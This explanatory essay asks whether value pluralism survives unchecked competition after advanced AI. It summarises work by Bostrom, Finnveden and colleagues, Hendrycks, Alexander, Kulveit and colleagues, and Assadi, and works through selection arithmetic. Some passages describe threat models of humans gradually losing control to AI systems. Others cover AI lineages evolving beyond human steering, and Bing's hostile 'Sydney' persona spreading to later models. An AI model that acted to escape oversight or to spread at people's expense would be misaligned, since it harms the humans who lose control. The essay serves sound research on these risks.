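# Does Pluralism Survive Without Enforcement After Advanced AI?

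## What it would mean for pluralism to erode

Pluralism is a lasting state in which groups with different values each keep enough resources and freedom to live by them. Some researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it could end without anyone intending it. If many groups and AI systems with different values compete, and no one limits the competition, the values that spread fastest may crowd out the rest. Others reply that groups whose values spread more slowly can copy whatever works, strike bargains, or hold on to what they have. The dispute draws on evolutionary biology, economics and political philosophy.

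Suppose four communities each own a quarter of the world's wealth and have AI systems that can do any work their members want done. One spends on worship, one on music and leisure, and one on wild land and animals. The fourth reinvests everything it earns. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the three spending communities spend two-fifths of their earnings, their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The saving community owns half of all wealth after 57 years and 99 per cent after 296 years. By then, nobody has robbed anyone or changed anyone's mind, and each spending community is more than 6,000 times as rich as when it started.

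Whether pluralism has eroded in that world depends on what the last 1 per cent can still buy. Choral music costs about the same however rich the neighbours are, so the music lovers may be fine. But whether they can get land, or an army big enough to deter the savers, depends on their relative wealth.

### Who holds power, and who can limit it

The four communities live in a multipolar world, one with several independent powers, none able to overrule the others. The contrasting term is *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and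 otherwise stayed out of sight would all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Pluralism can be absent among rival powers, since they may all want the same thing, and it may survive under a singleton. Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He even counts it as a singleton if all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values, though nobody rules them. The idea interests him because a singleton could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot, such as evolution in directions nobody wants.

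Enforcement is the ability to stop or penalise actors who would break agreed limits, including the strongest of them. Say the four communities agree at the start that none may own more than 40 per cent. The savers reach that cap after about 36 years, when the other three together still own 60 per cent and could enforce the limit if they cooperated. If they don't enforce it then, they will have much less to enforce it with a century later.

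The last basic term is lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, call a feature of the long-run future locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and only a much smaller set of possibilities had non-trivial probability afterwards. They use *global value lock-in* for the case where all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller subset of the original possibilities and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

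An older definition of lock-in, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, depends on whether anyone can still make a change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid it because it is often hard to say who has which options, for instance when someone has built an AI system to dislike certain changes. The research organisation Forethought adopts their definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and points out that a test based on ability would miss rulers who could change society but never do. Forethought concedes that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary dependence on past events.

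Lock-in can happen without uniformity. In one example from Finnveden and colleagues, many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, which would lock in a multipolar world.

### How values come under selection

Selection is the process by which types that grow or spread faster come to make up more of a population. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gives three conditions for it: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary.

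Lewontin's conditions can apply to values because they allow cultural as well as genetic inheritance. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. In the same way, the savers gain on the spenders without taking anything from them.

Values can meet the three conditions by several routes. The most familiar is reproduction, where a group has many children and raises them in its beliefs. Similarly, a firm that runs another thousand instances of an AI system copies whatever goals the system has. Values can also spread by conversion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out that ideas spread without biological reproduction, because selection requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Nazism, one of his examples, spread from person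 to person and drove its adherents into a war that killed millions of Germans, so an idea can spread even while it harms the people who hold it.

In the four-community case, selection works through accumulated wealth. This case stretches the biological analogy furthest, since nobody needs to have a child. The population consists of units of wealth, each belonging to an owner who wants something, and inheritance means that the owner still wants the same thing the next year.

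New technology can change which values have the advantage. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which packed people together, favoured hierarchical political systems and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy.

Values have usually eroded as they passed from one generation to the next. The savers' 296 years would span about ten human generations, each of which would have to leave the fortune alone. Real heirs convert, marry out, squander the money or give it away. If the grandchildren start spending like everyone else, the savers' share stops rising.

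### What advanced AI changes

Labour is the first thing to change. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a present-day case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, and said that roughly 10,000 agents working at once had reached it in about 88 hours. No community could raise and train 10,000 mathematicians in that time. The case shows that a firm can multiply skilled work by running many copies of an AI agent. It does not show AI systems spreading their own values, since the firm decided to run the copies.

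The conditions for that kind of selection may still be forming. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe families of AI models that replicate through deployment and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing power and capital. Researchers disagree about how far along this is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the dangerous kind of scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that both sides consider uncontrolled evolution of AI a serious threat. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI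 needs operational risk thresholds* that nobody has yet turned the distinction into something a regulator could measure.

The distinction applies both within each community and among them. Each of the four communities could be a perfect breeder, with AI systems that faithfully serve its values, while the four together still form an ecosystem, because nobody sets the terms on which communities succeed. Making AI do what its owners want would therefore not stop the savers.

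AI also changes inheritance, because what a system has learned can be copied directly into its successors. An animal's genes do not carry what it learned in its lifetime, so each generation has to learn it again, from its elders or on its own. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, members of a lineage choose between two actions, one of which succeeds with probability p. The lineage grows fastest when the share choosing that action, f, equals p. Otherwise it loses p log(p/f) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−f)) of logarithmic growth in each generation. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.5, its typical growth factor is about 17.5 per cent below that of a rival whose f equals p.

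If the world changes so that p moves, a population whose behaviour is fixed at birth must wait for better-suited lineages to multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Lineages that learn and pass on what they learn do not have to wait. Those that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt fastest, provided their learning is effective enough. But only behaviour adapts in this model, and a community might learn to act like its rivals without coming to want what they want.

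Death also matters less, though it is unclear how much it ever mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing. In any case, AI systems do not age, and their owners can store copies in many places.

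Their successors could also be predictable. Forethought expects that the vast majority of new beings after advanced AI will be designed, with preferences that someone chose. Storing those values is the easier part, because a computer can keep many copies of the data and go by the majority, so that the chance of an uncorrected random error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that an AI system's goals would stay the same as it learned, and they propose restarting the original version from time to time to check on its successors.

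The speed of selection depends on the gap between the savers' and spenders' growth rates, so higher returns don't always make it faster. If AI raises returns tenfold and the spenders still use up two-fifths of their income, the savers' wealth grows at 50 per cent a year and the spenders' at 30, and the savers own half the world in about 8 years and 99 per cent in about 40. But if AI made everyone so rich that the spenders could satisfy themselves with a small fraction of their income and grow at 48 per cent, the savers would need 82 years to reach half, which is longer than in the original example.

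### Faster selection or a freeze

Most of these changes can speed up selection, though faster growth does so only when it widens the gap between savers and spenders. Owners can copy their workforce, pass on their values intact and never retire, so the inheritance of values, previously the weak step in selection, becomes reliable. But a freeze also consists of faithful inheritance. If people in power can keep their own values fixed, choose their successors' values and stay in office indefinitely, the values of whoever holds power when this becomes possible could last a very long time.

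Finnveden and colleagues contrast two pictures of the future. In one, Darwinian pressure drives intelligent life toward maximal reproductive fitness. In the other, people could stabilise many features of society for millions of years or more, in many different forms, so the outcome depends on what happens early. They argue that the second is feasible once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They do not claim it will happen, and they grant that someone could reasonably argue that the Darwinian outcome is probable.

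Which picture fits depends largely on whether some of those with power keep growing faster than others. Past technologies shifted influence from some values to others because the contenders started out roughly equal. Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that an invention would let a weak faction with different values overtake a coalition that is already dominant and has unlimited loyal AI labour.

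Dominance could build up gradually. Forethought describes leaders who can hold power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". A freeze could also happen without a dominant power, under defence dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. Whoever settled a star system first might then keep it indefinitely.

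Some arrangements held in place by restrictions would weaken once those restrictions ended. In Lo and Zhao's coexistence model, human restrictions can make AI that benefits humans prevalent, but this behaviour gradually erodes after the restrictions end unless humans keep rewarding it.

The date of a freeze would matter a great deal. In the original example, freezing everyone's share in year 10 leaves the savers with 29 per cent, while freezing it in year 296 leaves them with 99 per cent, because selection has by then reduced everyone else's share to 1 per cent.

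### Losing share, disappearing and converging

Pluralism could erode in three senses: some values lose relative share, some disappear, or everyone's values converge. These are easy to confuse, but each could be true while the others are false.

The four-community case supports only the claim about share. To show that this claim holds in the real world, a researcher would need data on how fast groups with different values grow, whether through savings, births, converts or copies of AI systems, and some reason to think the differences in growth will last. Even good evidence for both would not establish whether any value is in danger.

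A competitive disadvantage alone makes a variant rarer but does not eliminate it. In Lewontin's example of the evening primrose, one kind of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1, and the losing gene becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. His formula for the loser's share in generation t is p₀ × m⁻ᵗ, where p₀ is the starting share and m is the winner's advantage. This share never reaches zero, but a real gene dies out because a population has a finite number of plants, and eventually none of them carries it.

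A way of life might disappear because it becomes too small to staff a school or defend a border, or because a winner who already holds 99 per cent of resources wants the rest. The relevant evidence is therefore about minimum sizes, property rights and what the winners want, which growth rates don't measure.

Some mixtures also last. Lewontin describes moulds in which two kinds of cell nucleus each make a substance the other lacks, so neither can drive the other out. He thought selection that depends on the make-up of the population (frequency-dependent selection) might even be the usual kind. Communities that need one another's products could be in a similar position, though it is far from obvious whether they would still need them once AI can make everything.

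Groups can converge without any of them disappearing. Hendrycks's example of web browsers includes all three outcomes. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft eventually retired it. Microsoft stayed in the business by becoming more like its rival, with a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Communities might do the same under pressure. They might also converge for a happier reason, if reflection leads different cultures toward the same moral conclusions. Census figures could miss either kind of convergence, because communities can keep a stable size while only superficial differences, such as dress, remain between them. To detect it, a researcher has to find out whether members still want what they used to want.

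### Many values and good values

A world can remain plural even if the values that survive in it are bad. Hendrycks fears that competition will favour AI agents that are selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Many lineages of such agents with different goals would still count as diversity. Conversely, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to lock in some basic human rights, which would deliberately narrow the range of values that powerful actors can act on.

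The usual argument for spreading power, which Bostrom makes, is that if one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or set a better example, whereas under a bad singleton nobody can. This is a case for variety as insurance against error, and it is somewhat weaker if competition has already made the rival powers alike. Others value variety for its own sake, or think that people are entitled to live by their own values even when they live badly. Someone who wants variety only as insurance could accept the disappearance of a cruel way of life without regret, while someone who holds either of the other views would have to count it as a loss.

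## The argument that free competition removes weaker values

In the four-community case, the savers overtake everyone else because worship, music and wild land slow a community's growth and give it no competitive advantage. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what would happen if the same were true of almost everything people value, perhaps including consciousness.

He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Life started as simple replicators and later produced minds, language and science, and in the last few centuries people have become far richer and longer-lived. The Panglossian concludes that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will keep moving in a good direction.

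Bostrom replies that past progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone evolved who could wonder about it. Observers on the few remaining planets would look back on a long record of success, just as humans do, so the record can't show that success was likely. His longer reply is that even a nearly inevitable trend can end. He sets aside asteroids, pandemics and other sudden disasters, as well as declines in complexity. In the cases that interest him, life keeps getting more complex while the things worth having disappear.

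### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

One scenario starts with uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Later, engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect parts from different people. An upload that used to do its own accounts starts renting time on an arithmetic module, then on a language module, and finally on an executive module that manages its affairs according to its goals. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, but they are less productive than those who outsource it and lose ground to them.

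The result could be a rich and intricate society with no conscious members. Bostrom does not object to minds made of silicon. He compares the outsourced systems to multinational corporations, which are very complex but, most people think, feel nothing beyond what their employees feel.

Mental modules might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, and Bostrom admits that standardising them could prove almost completely unworkable. But he sees no reason to be confident of that, since the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons. He gives no evidence that a mind could lose consciousness without becoming less capable. His argument requires only that nobody can rule this out, which makes it hard to refute and hard to assign a probability to.

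In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, sport and parenthood came easily to humans because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that those dispositions will keep helping.

### Why present comfort may be temporary

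People already compete in markets, yet they still spend time singing and going on holiday. Bostrom explains this by arguing that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning their desires suit conditions they no longer live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and for bringing up children rather than for reproductive success. If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom would expect people's desires to catch up, perhaps through an instinctive dislike of contraception or the spread of religions that forbid it.

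Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, helped by slow human reproduction. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days, faster than any economy could grow. A welfare programme that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, and average income would fall until few could afford to make another copy.

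The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming uploads. If income doubled once a century, it would grow in a million years by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy. Income growth must therefore stop, but some groups will keep having many children, and Hanson expects income per person to fall to near subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it". He calls the present the dream time because people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and impractical values without suffering much for it.

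Hanson makes a good arithmetical case that income cannot grow forever. The claim that population will then use up the surplus also assumes that people stay free to have as many children as they like. A commenter on the essay objected that whoever is in charge would restrict births wherever they caused problems. That might work for a while in one territory, but whether it lasts depends on whether faster-growing neighbours can move in.

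Hanson is also much less gloomy than Bostrom about where this leads, since he expects these poor descendants to be basically happy. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years later, he thinks he had overlooked how fast culture now changes from within and had thought little about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. He also thinks cultural variety and selection pressure have both fallen recently. If he is right, the modern loss of variety is poor evidence for Bostrom's mechanism, because selection was weakening at the same time.

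### Could art and play survive as advertising?

The disequilibrium cannot explain every apparently useless habit, because humans already had many of them in the Pleistocene. One evolutionary explanation is that such habits are hard-to-fake signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthy mates. Writing a poem or throwing a lavish party might advertise a person's qualities in the same way. If future beings also need to advertise their qualities, perhaps they will keep writing poems.

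Bostrom can't rule out that costly displays would survive as signals of quality, but he has three doubts. First, much flamboyant display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Second, future beings could prove their qualities more easily by letting auditors inspect them directly. Professional lenders today already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's Rolex. Third, costly signals need not be worth anything in themselves. For example, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

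The point about auditors is weaker than it looks, because people who could prove their wealth with bank statements still buy expensive watches. Bostrom could answer that this is another habit that selection has not yet had time to remove.

### Losing everything and losing ground

Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and the hobbyist's interests *eudaemonic agents*. They might lose to their competitors in either of two senses. They might gradually lose their resources and go extinct, which is the usual outcome in ecology. Or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

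Bostrom thinks the loss of share would still be a disaster, even if the eudaemonic agents were perfectly safe, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He is judging by how much good the universe contains. Someone who wants as much music as possible would agree with him, but someone who cares mainly about whether the music lovers can live by their own values might not.

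Bostrom considers a falling share a disaster only if the resources would otherwise have gone to something better. He grants that non-eudaemonic agents, such as property-owning robots without feelings, could benefit everyone else if they made the economy large enough, because a tenth of a vast economy can be worth more than the whole of a small one.

### Why ownership may not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents, even if they start with plenty of property. The case for protection is that they could save enough to stay safe and spend the rest on the life they want.

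Property rights may fail, since powerful competitors could seize what the eudaemonic agents own or get governments to transfer it by law. The eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to be less productive and so to lose on balance. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover the resources of space, which nobody owns yet and which faster-growing agents could claim first.

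A group may also shrink because its members change their values. Suppose no one steals anything and both types grow equally fast, but in each generation 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents, or of their children, adopt the competitors' way of life. The eudaemonic group loses half its share in 69 generations. Bostrom concludes that at least as many agents must convert in the other direction to prevent this. A lower rate of conversion back can still stop the decline, though at a smaller share. If 0.1 per cent of the competitors convert back in each generation, the eudaemonic share levels off at about 9 per cent instead of falling to zero.

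His remaining reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $10 to know that eudaemonic life will exist in the distant future, and protecting it costs $5 million. If everyone gave $5, everyone would be better off. But one person's $5 pays for only a millionth of the protection, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to the giver. So everyone keeps their money, and eudaemonic life disappears.

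Bostrom thinks that preventing the competitors from arising would not work either. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but new kinds of agent would still emerge from learning, growth and new combinations of modules. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. He therefore thinks society must change which traits succeed, for instance through taxes and subsidies.

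### Why a local power cannot do it alone

If the music lovers control a territory and pass laws that make music profitable, they change what succeeds at home, but their territory still competes with the savers' territory. Bostrom argues that unless the laws maximise the territory's total output, selection then operates between territories. A compulsory rest day that made people more productive over the whole week would not put the territory at a disadvantage. A subsidy for choirs probably would, and over time the musical territory would shrink in importance, disappear or repeal the subsidy.

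If the music lovers foresee that they will fall behind, they may cut back on concerts long before any rival threatens them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer evolution, because it has no outside competitor.

Slower growth alone would only make the territory less important. It could survive and keep its laws unless its rivals could invade it, cut off something it needs or tempt its people away.

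Bostrom writes that there is no strong reason either for or against assuming that the future rewards agents who give up what is valuable. He argues that if competition does lead to such a future by default, only a singleton could prevent it in the long run. He treats whether anyone should work toward a singleton now as a separate question, since it might turn into a permanent global tyranny.

### How people can lose values they all share

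Bostrom's eudaemonic agents mostly lose to agents who want something else. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes traps in which everyone can start with the same values and still lose them. He imagines rats on an island with more food than they can eat. They make art until the population grows so large that food runs short. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time foraging. Its members die a little less often than the others, and after some generations no rat makes art. Any group that tries to bring it back dies out.

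Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and the competition for houses near good schools. Someone sacrifices a thing they value for an advantage, and the others must do the same or fall behind. Once everyone has done so, no one has an advantage, and they have all lost what they gave up. In the four-community case, this would mean the music lovers choosing to give up concerts to keep up with the other communities.

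Alexander names four things that hold such traps back. There may be resources to spare, as there were for the first rats. Bodies have limits, so an employer who never lets workers sleep gets less work out of them. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people can coordinate through governments, guilds or social disapproval. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, but thinks it could either help or hinder coordination.

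*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, is more optimistic. Its main objection is that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that 95 per cent would make a great difference. The four communities provide a test of one version of this claim. Suppose the savers give 5 per cent of their income to the spenders, who spend two-fifths of it, as they do of their other income. The savers' wealth then grows at 4.75 per cent a year instead of 5, and the spenders' share settles at about 8 per cent instead of falling toward zero.

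But savers who give nothing still grow at 5 per cent. If they start with 1 per cent of the saving community's wealth, they will hold half of it after about 1,900 years, and the gifts will slowly dwindle. Slight generosity can therefore sustain weaker groups for a very long time, but it needs protection of its own to last forever.

### Gradual disempowerment

Alexander notes that a coffee plantation can't treat its workers too badly while it needs them, and that coffee-picking robots remove this restraint. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this point to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work and thought. Labour receives about 60 per cent of national income in the United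 States, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Coffee reaches the people who want it largely because they can earn the money to pay for it.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to one that lets AI systems decide. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes also affect one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. This can all happen without any AI system seeking power and without a sudden jump in AI ability.

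Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguishes a falling share from extinction. In the relative case, people may stay rich through capital ownership or a basic income but have less and less control over the economy. In the absolute case, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems bid for the same resources and use them more efficiently. The researchers compare the relative case to the present situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and cultural ties are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who have little power in the states where they live.

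Their section on culture adds a way for values to spread that does not depend on wealth. Until now, ideas have needed human hosts, so an idea that ruined its hosts tended to die with them. Machines could remove that limit. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and users' posts about it ended up in the training data of later models, and unrelated systems now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The example is modest, since the harm was small, users went looking for the character, and companies now modify their models to suppress it.

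The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and states still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

The outcome would also differ from the one in Bostrom's scenarios. Religious and secular people, or conservatives and socialists, could all lose influence to AI systems that differ widely from one another.

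### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi puts the worry in a form that can be quantified. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The outcome must differ significantly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand. Neither a compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied nor competition set up on purpose, such as an election, qualifies. His main historical example is the spread of farming.

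A future that nobody chose need not be bad. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for competition that permanently destroys much of what the future could have been worth. Hanson's crowded world could be an evolutionary future without value erosion if he is right that it would be happy and if nothing much better was possible. Assadi thinks the best possible futures may be so much better than merely good ones that an unguided process would probably miss them, but he leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be. Such a future could even be plural, with many kinds of agent living in ways that nobody would have chosen.

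He names three conditions, each of which could prevent such a future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves.
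- A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders could go on hunting and gathering while farmers had no ships that could reach them.

His formula follows from the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three are missing. With "|" meaning "given":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

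Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so that person should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 21 per cent. This is a minimum because the conditions only make it possible to avoid such a future. A world government might do nothing about competition, or it might collapse after a million years, a small part of the time left to life on Earth. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI systems first. If that chance were 10 per cent, the minimum would fall to about 19 per cent.

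Assadi aims to show that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one condition will hold. This is right, but it requires less confidence in any single condition than it may seem to. Someone who thinks each of the three conditions is 80 per cent likely, even if the ones before it have failed, would put the chance of an evolutionary future at a minimum of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

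### What if all three conditions are missing?

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three are missing, but the formula holds only if such a future is then inevitable. If its chance is only 50 per cent, the minimum in the illustration drops from 21 to 10.5 per cent.

One reason to doubt that competition will inevitably remove weaker values is that selection can be too slow to matter. Assadi himself points to practices that survive despite apparent disadvantages, such as strict limits on nuclear power and features of some constitutions and religions. He thinks they survive partly because technology keeps changing what works. For example, a practice that starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and grows 1 per cent a year faster than its rivals would need more than 900 years to reach 99 per cent. If a new technology removed its advantage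 after 200 years, it would have reached only about 7 per cent.

Assadi answers that technological change may eventually slow or stop, which would give selection time to finish. This is a good answer if the advantage is permanent and rivals can't adopt the practice without giving up what they value.

AI systems that kept their owners' values fixed could also help by blocking one of Assadi's routes to an evolutionary future, the route in which competition changes what the competitors want. But these systems would not slow the savers down.

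The conditions may also come in degrees. Nations might ban only the worst practices while defence is only fairly cheap. Neither the treaty nor the defences would be strong, but together they might be enough. Competition might also happen to produce an outcome that most people would have accepted, as it sometimes does now when firms compete to please their customers.

Someone could save the assumption by defining the conditions more broadly. Assadi already says that moral agreement would make strong coordination easier, and one could add partial treaties or any other arrangement that turned out to work. His claim would then be close to true by definition. But broader conditions are more likely to hold, so the probabilities in the formula would have to change. If the person in the illustration therefore lowered the chance of no strong coordination from 0.6 to 0.4, the minimum would fall from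 21 to 14 per cent.

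## What mathematical models of selection predict

Whether selection is too slow to matter depends on the size of the advantage, and a short calculation shows how long it takes. Suppose two types of group grow at constant rates, and call the difference between the rates g. If x is the faster type's share of the total, then after t years

x/(1−x) = x₀/(1−x₀) × e^(gt)

where x₀ is its share at the start. To go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the ratio on the left must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes 9.2/g years. That gives about 920 years for a gap of 1 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of a slowly spreading practice, and 92 years for a gap of 10 per cent.

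Selection is easy to miss in its early stages. If a type grows 1 per cent a year faster than the rest and starts with 1 per cent of the total, it still has less than 3 per cent after a century and takes about 460 years to reach half. A few generations of apparent stability are therefore weak evidence that nothing is being selected.

### Saving and spending

Two groups start with equal wealth and earn a 20 per cent return each year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income, so its wealth grows by 18 per cent a year. The second group's share of total wealth falls to 1 per cent after about 273 years, even though the group gets richer every year.

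The gap here is roughly the rate of return times the fraction of income spent, which is a tenth of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. The four communities have almost the same gap, because two-fifths of 5 per cent is also 2 per cent. So a group that spends a tenth of its income at a 20 per cent return loses share about as fast as one that spends two-fifths at a 5 per cent return. If AI raises returns, groups that want to keep their share will have to spend a much smaller fraction of their income than they do now.

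The spender could not keep getting richer at 18 per cent a year for all 273 years. It would end up about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as rich as when it started, and no economy limited by matter and energy could grow that much. If total wealth instead stays constant and the gap between the two groups' growth rates is the same, the spender's share falls just as before, but the spender ends up with a fiftieth of its original wealth. Bostrom's distinction between losing share and losing everything is therefore most reassuring while the economy is still growing.

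### Which traders survive in a market

Economists study a version of this question under the name "market selection." Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make money, whatever their reasoning. Later economists asked whether competition would leave only traders with accurate beliefs.

In their first model, from 1992, Blume and Easley defined dominance, survival and extinction by traders' shares of wealth in the long run, according to *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules*. The traders all save the same constant fraction of their wealth, so they differ only in what they invest in.

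*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for a market of this kind. Each year one of several possible events occurs, and each asset pays out only if a particular event does. When event s occurs, the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's changes by the ratio of the fractions they had bet on s. In the long run, the logarithm of the wealth ratio between traders n and m grows each year by an average of

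I(m) − I(n), where I = Σ qₛ log(qₛ/αₛ)

Here qₛ is the true probability of event s and αₛ is the fraction of wealth the trader bets on it. I is zero when the bets match the true probabilities and positive otherwise. The same penalty slows a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation when its behaviour doesn't match its environment.

Suppose that each year has a 60 per cent chance of being wet and a 40 per cent chance of being dry. One trader splits their bets 60–40 between wet and dry, and another splits them 50–50. The first gains 20 per cent on the second in every wet year and loses 20 per cent in every dry one, for an average gain of about 2 per cent a year. If they start equal, the 50–50 trader can expect to hold only 1 per cent of their combined wealth after about 228 years. This happens whether the 50–50 trader has the odds wrong or knows them and splits the money evenly out of caution.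 A trader who bets nothing on some possible event can lose everything the first time it occurs.

In this model, preferences matter when they make people invest too cautiously or too boldly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, reach a different result for economies in which people trade efficiently and can insure against any event. Survival then depends only on the accuracy of people's beliefs and on their discount factors, meaning how much weight they give to next year's consumption compared with this year's, and not on what they like to consume.

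If two groups differ in patience but both have accurate beliefs and value each doubling of consumption equally (logarithmic utility), the ratio of their consumption is multiplied each year by the ratio of their discount factors. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 and equal consumption at the start, the more patient group will have 99 per cent of their combined consumption after about 440 years.

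Many differences in values don't affect how well people do in such a market. Music lovers and golfers do equally well if they are equally patient and well informed. But people with urgent goals do worse. Someone who wants to feed hungry people today gives little weight to consumption in the distant future, and so loses share to someone who wants to build a cathedral in a thousand years.

The Oxford economist Thomas Norman connects these results to evolutionary theory. He shows that when agents have logarithmic utility and believe that the next state depends only on the present one, their shares of consumption follow the replicator equation, in which each type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the population average. With two types and a constant gap between their growth rates, the equation reduces to the formula at the start of this section.

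The conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Blume and Easley show that if people can't insure against everything, their tastes may affect who survives, and traders with accurate beliefs need not win. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), the selection result fails because new people keep entering the market. This resembles Bostrom's case of converts, in which a few converts to a shrinking group keep it from vanishing. In a separate 2006 draft, Blume and Easley found that the survival conditions in the earlier papers were necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still disappear.

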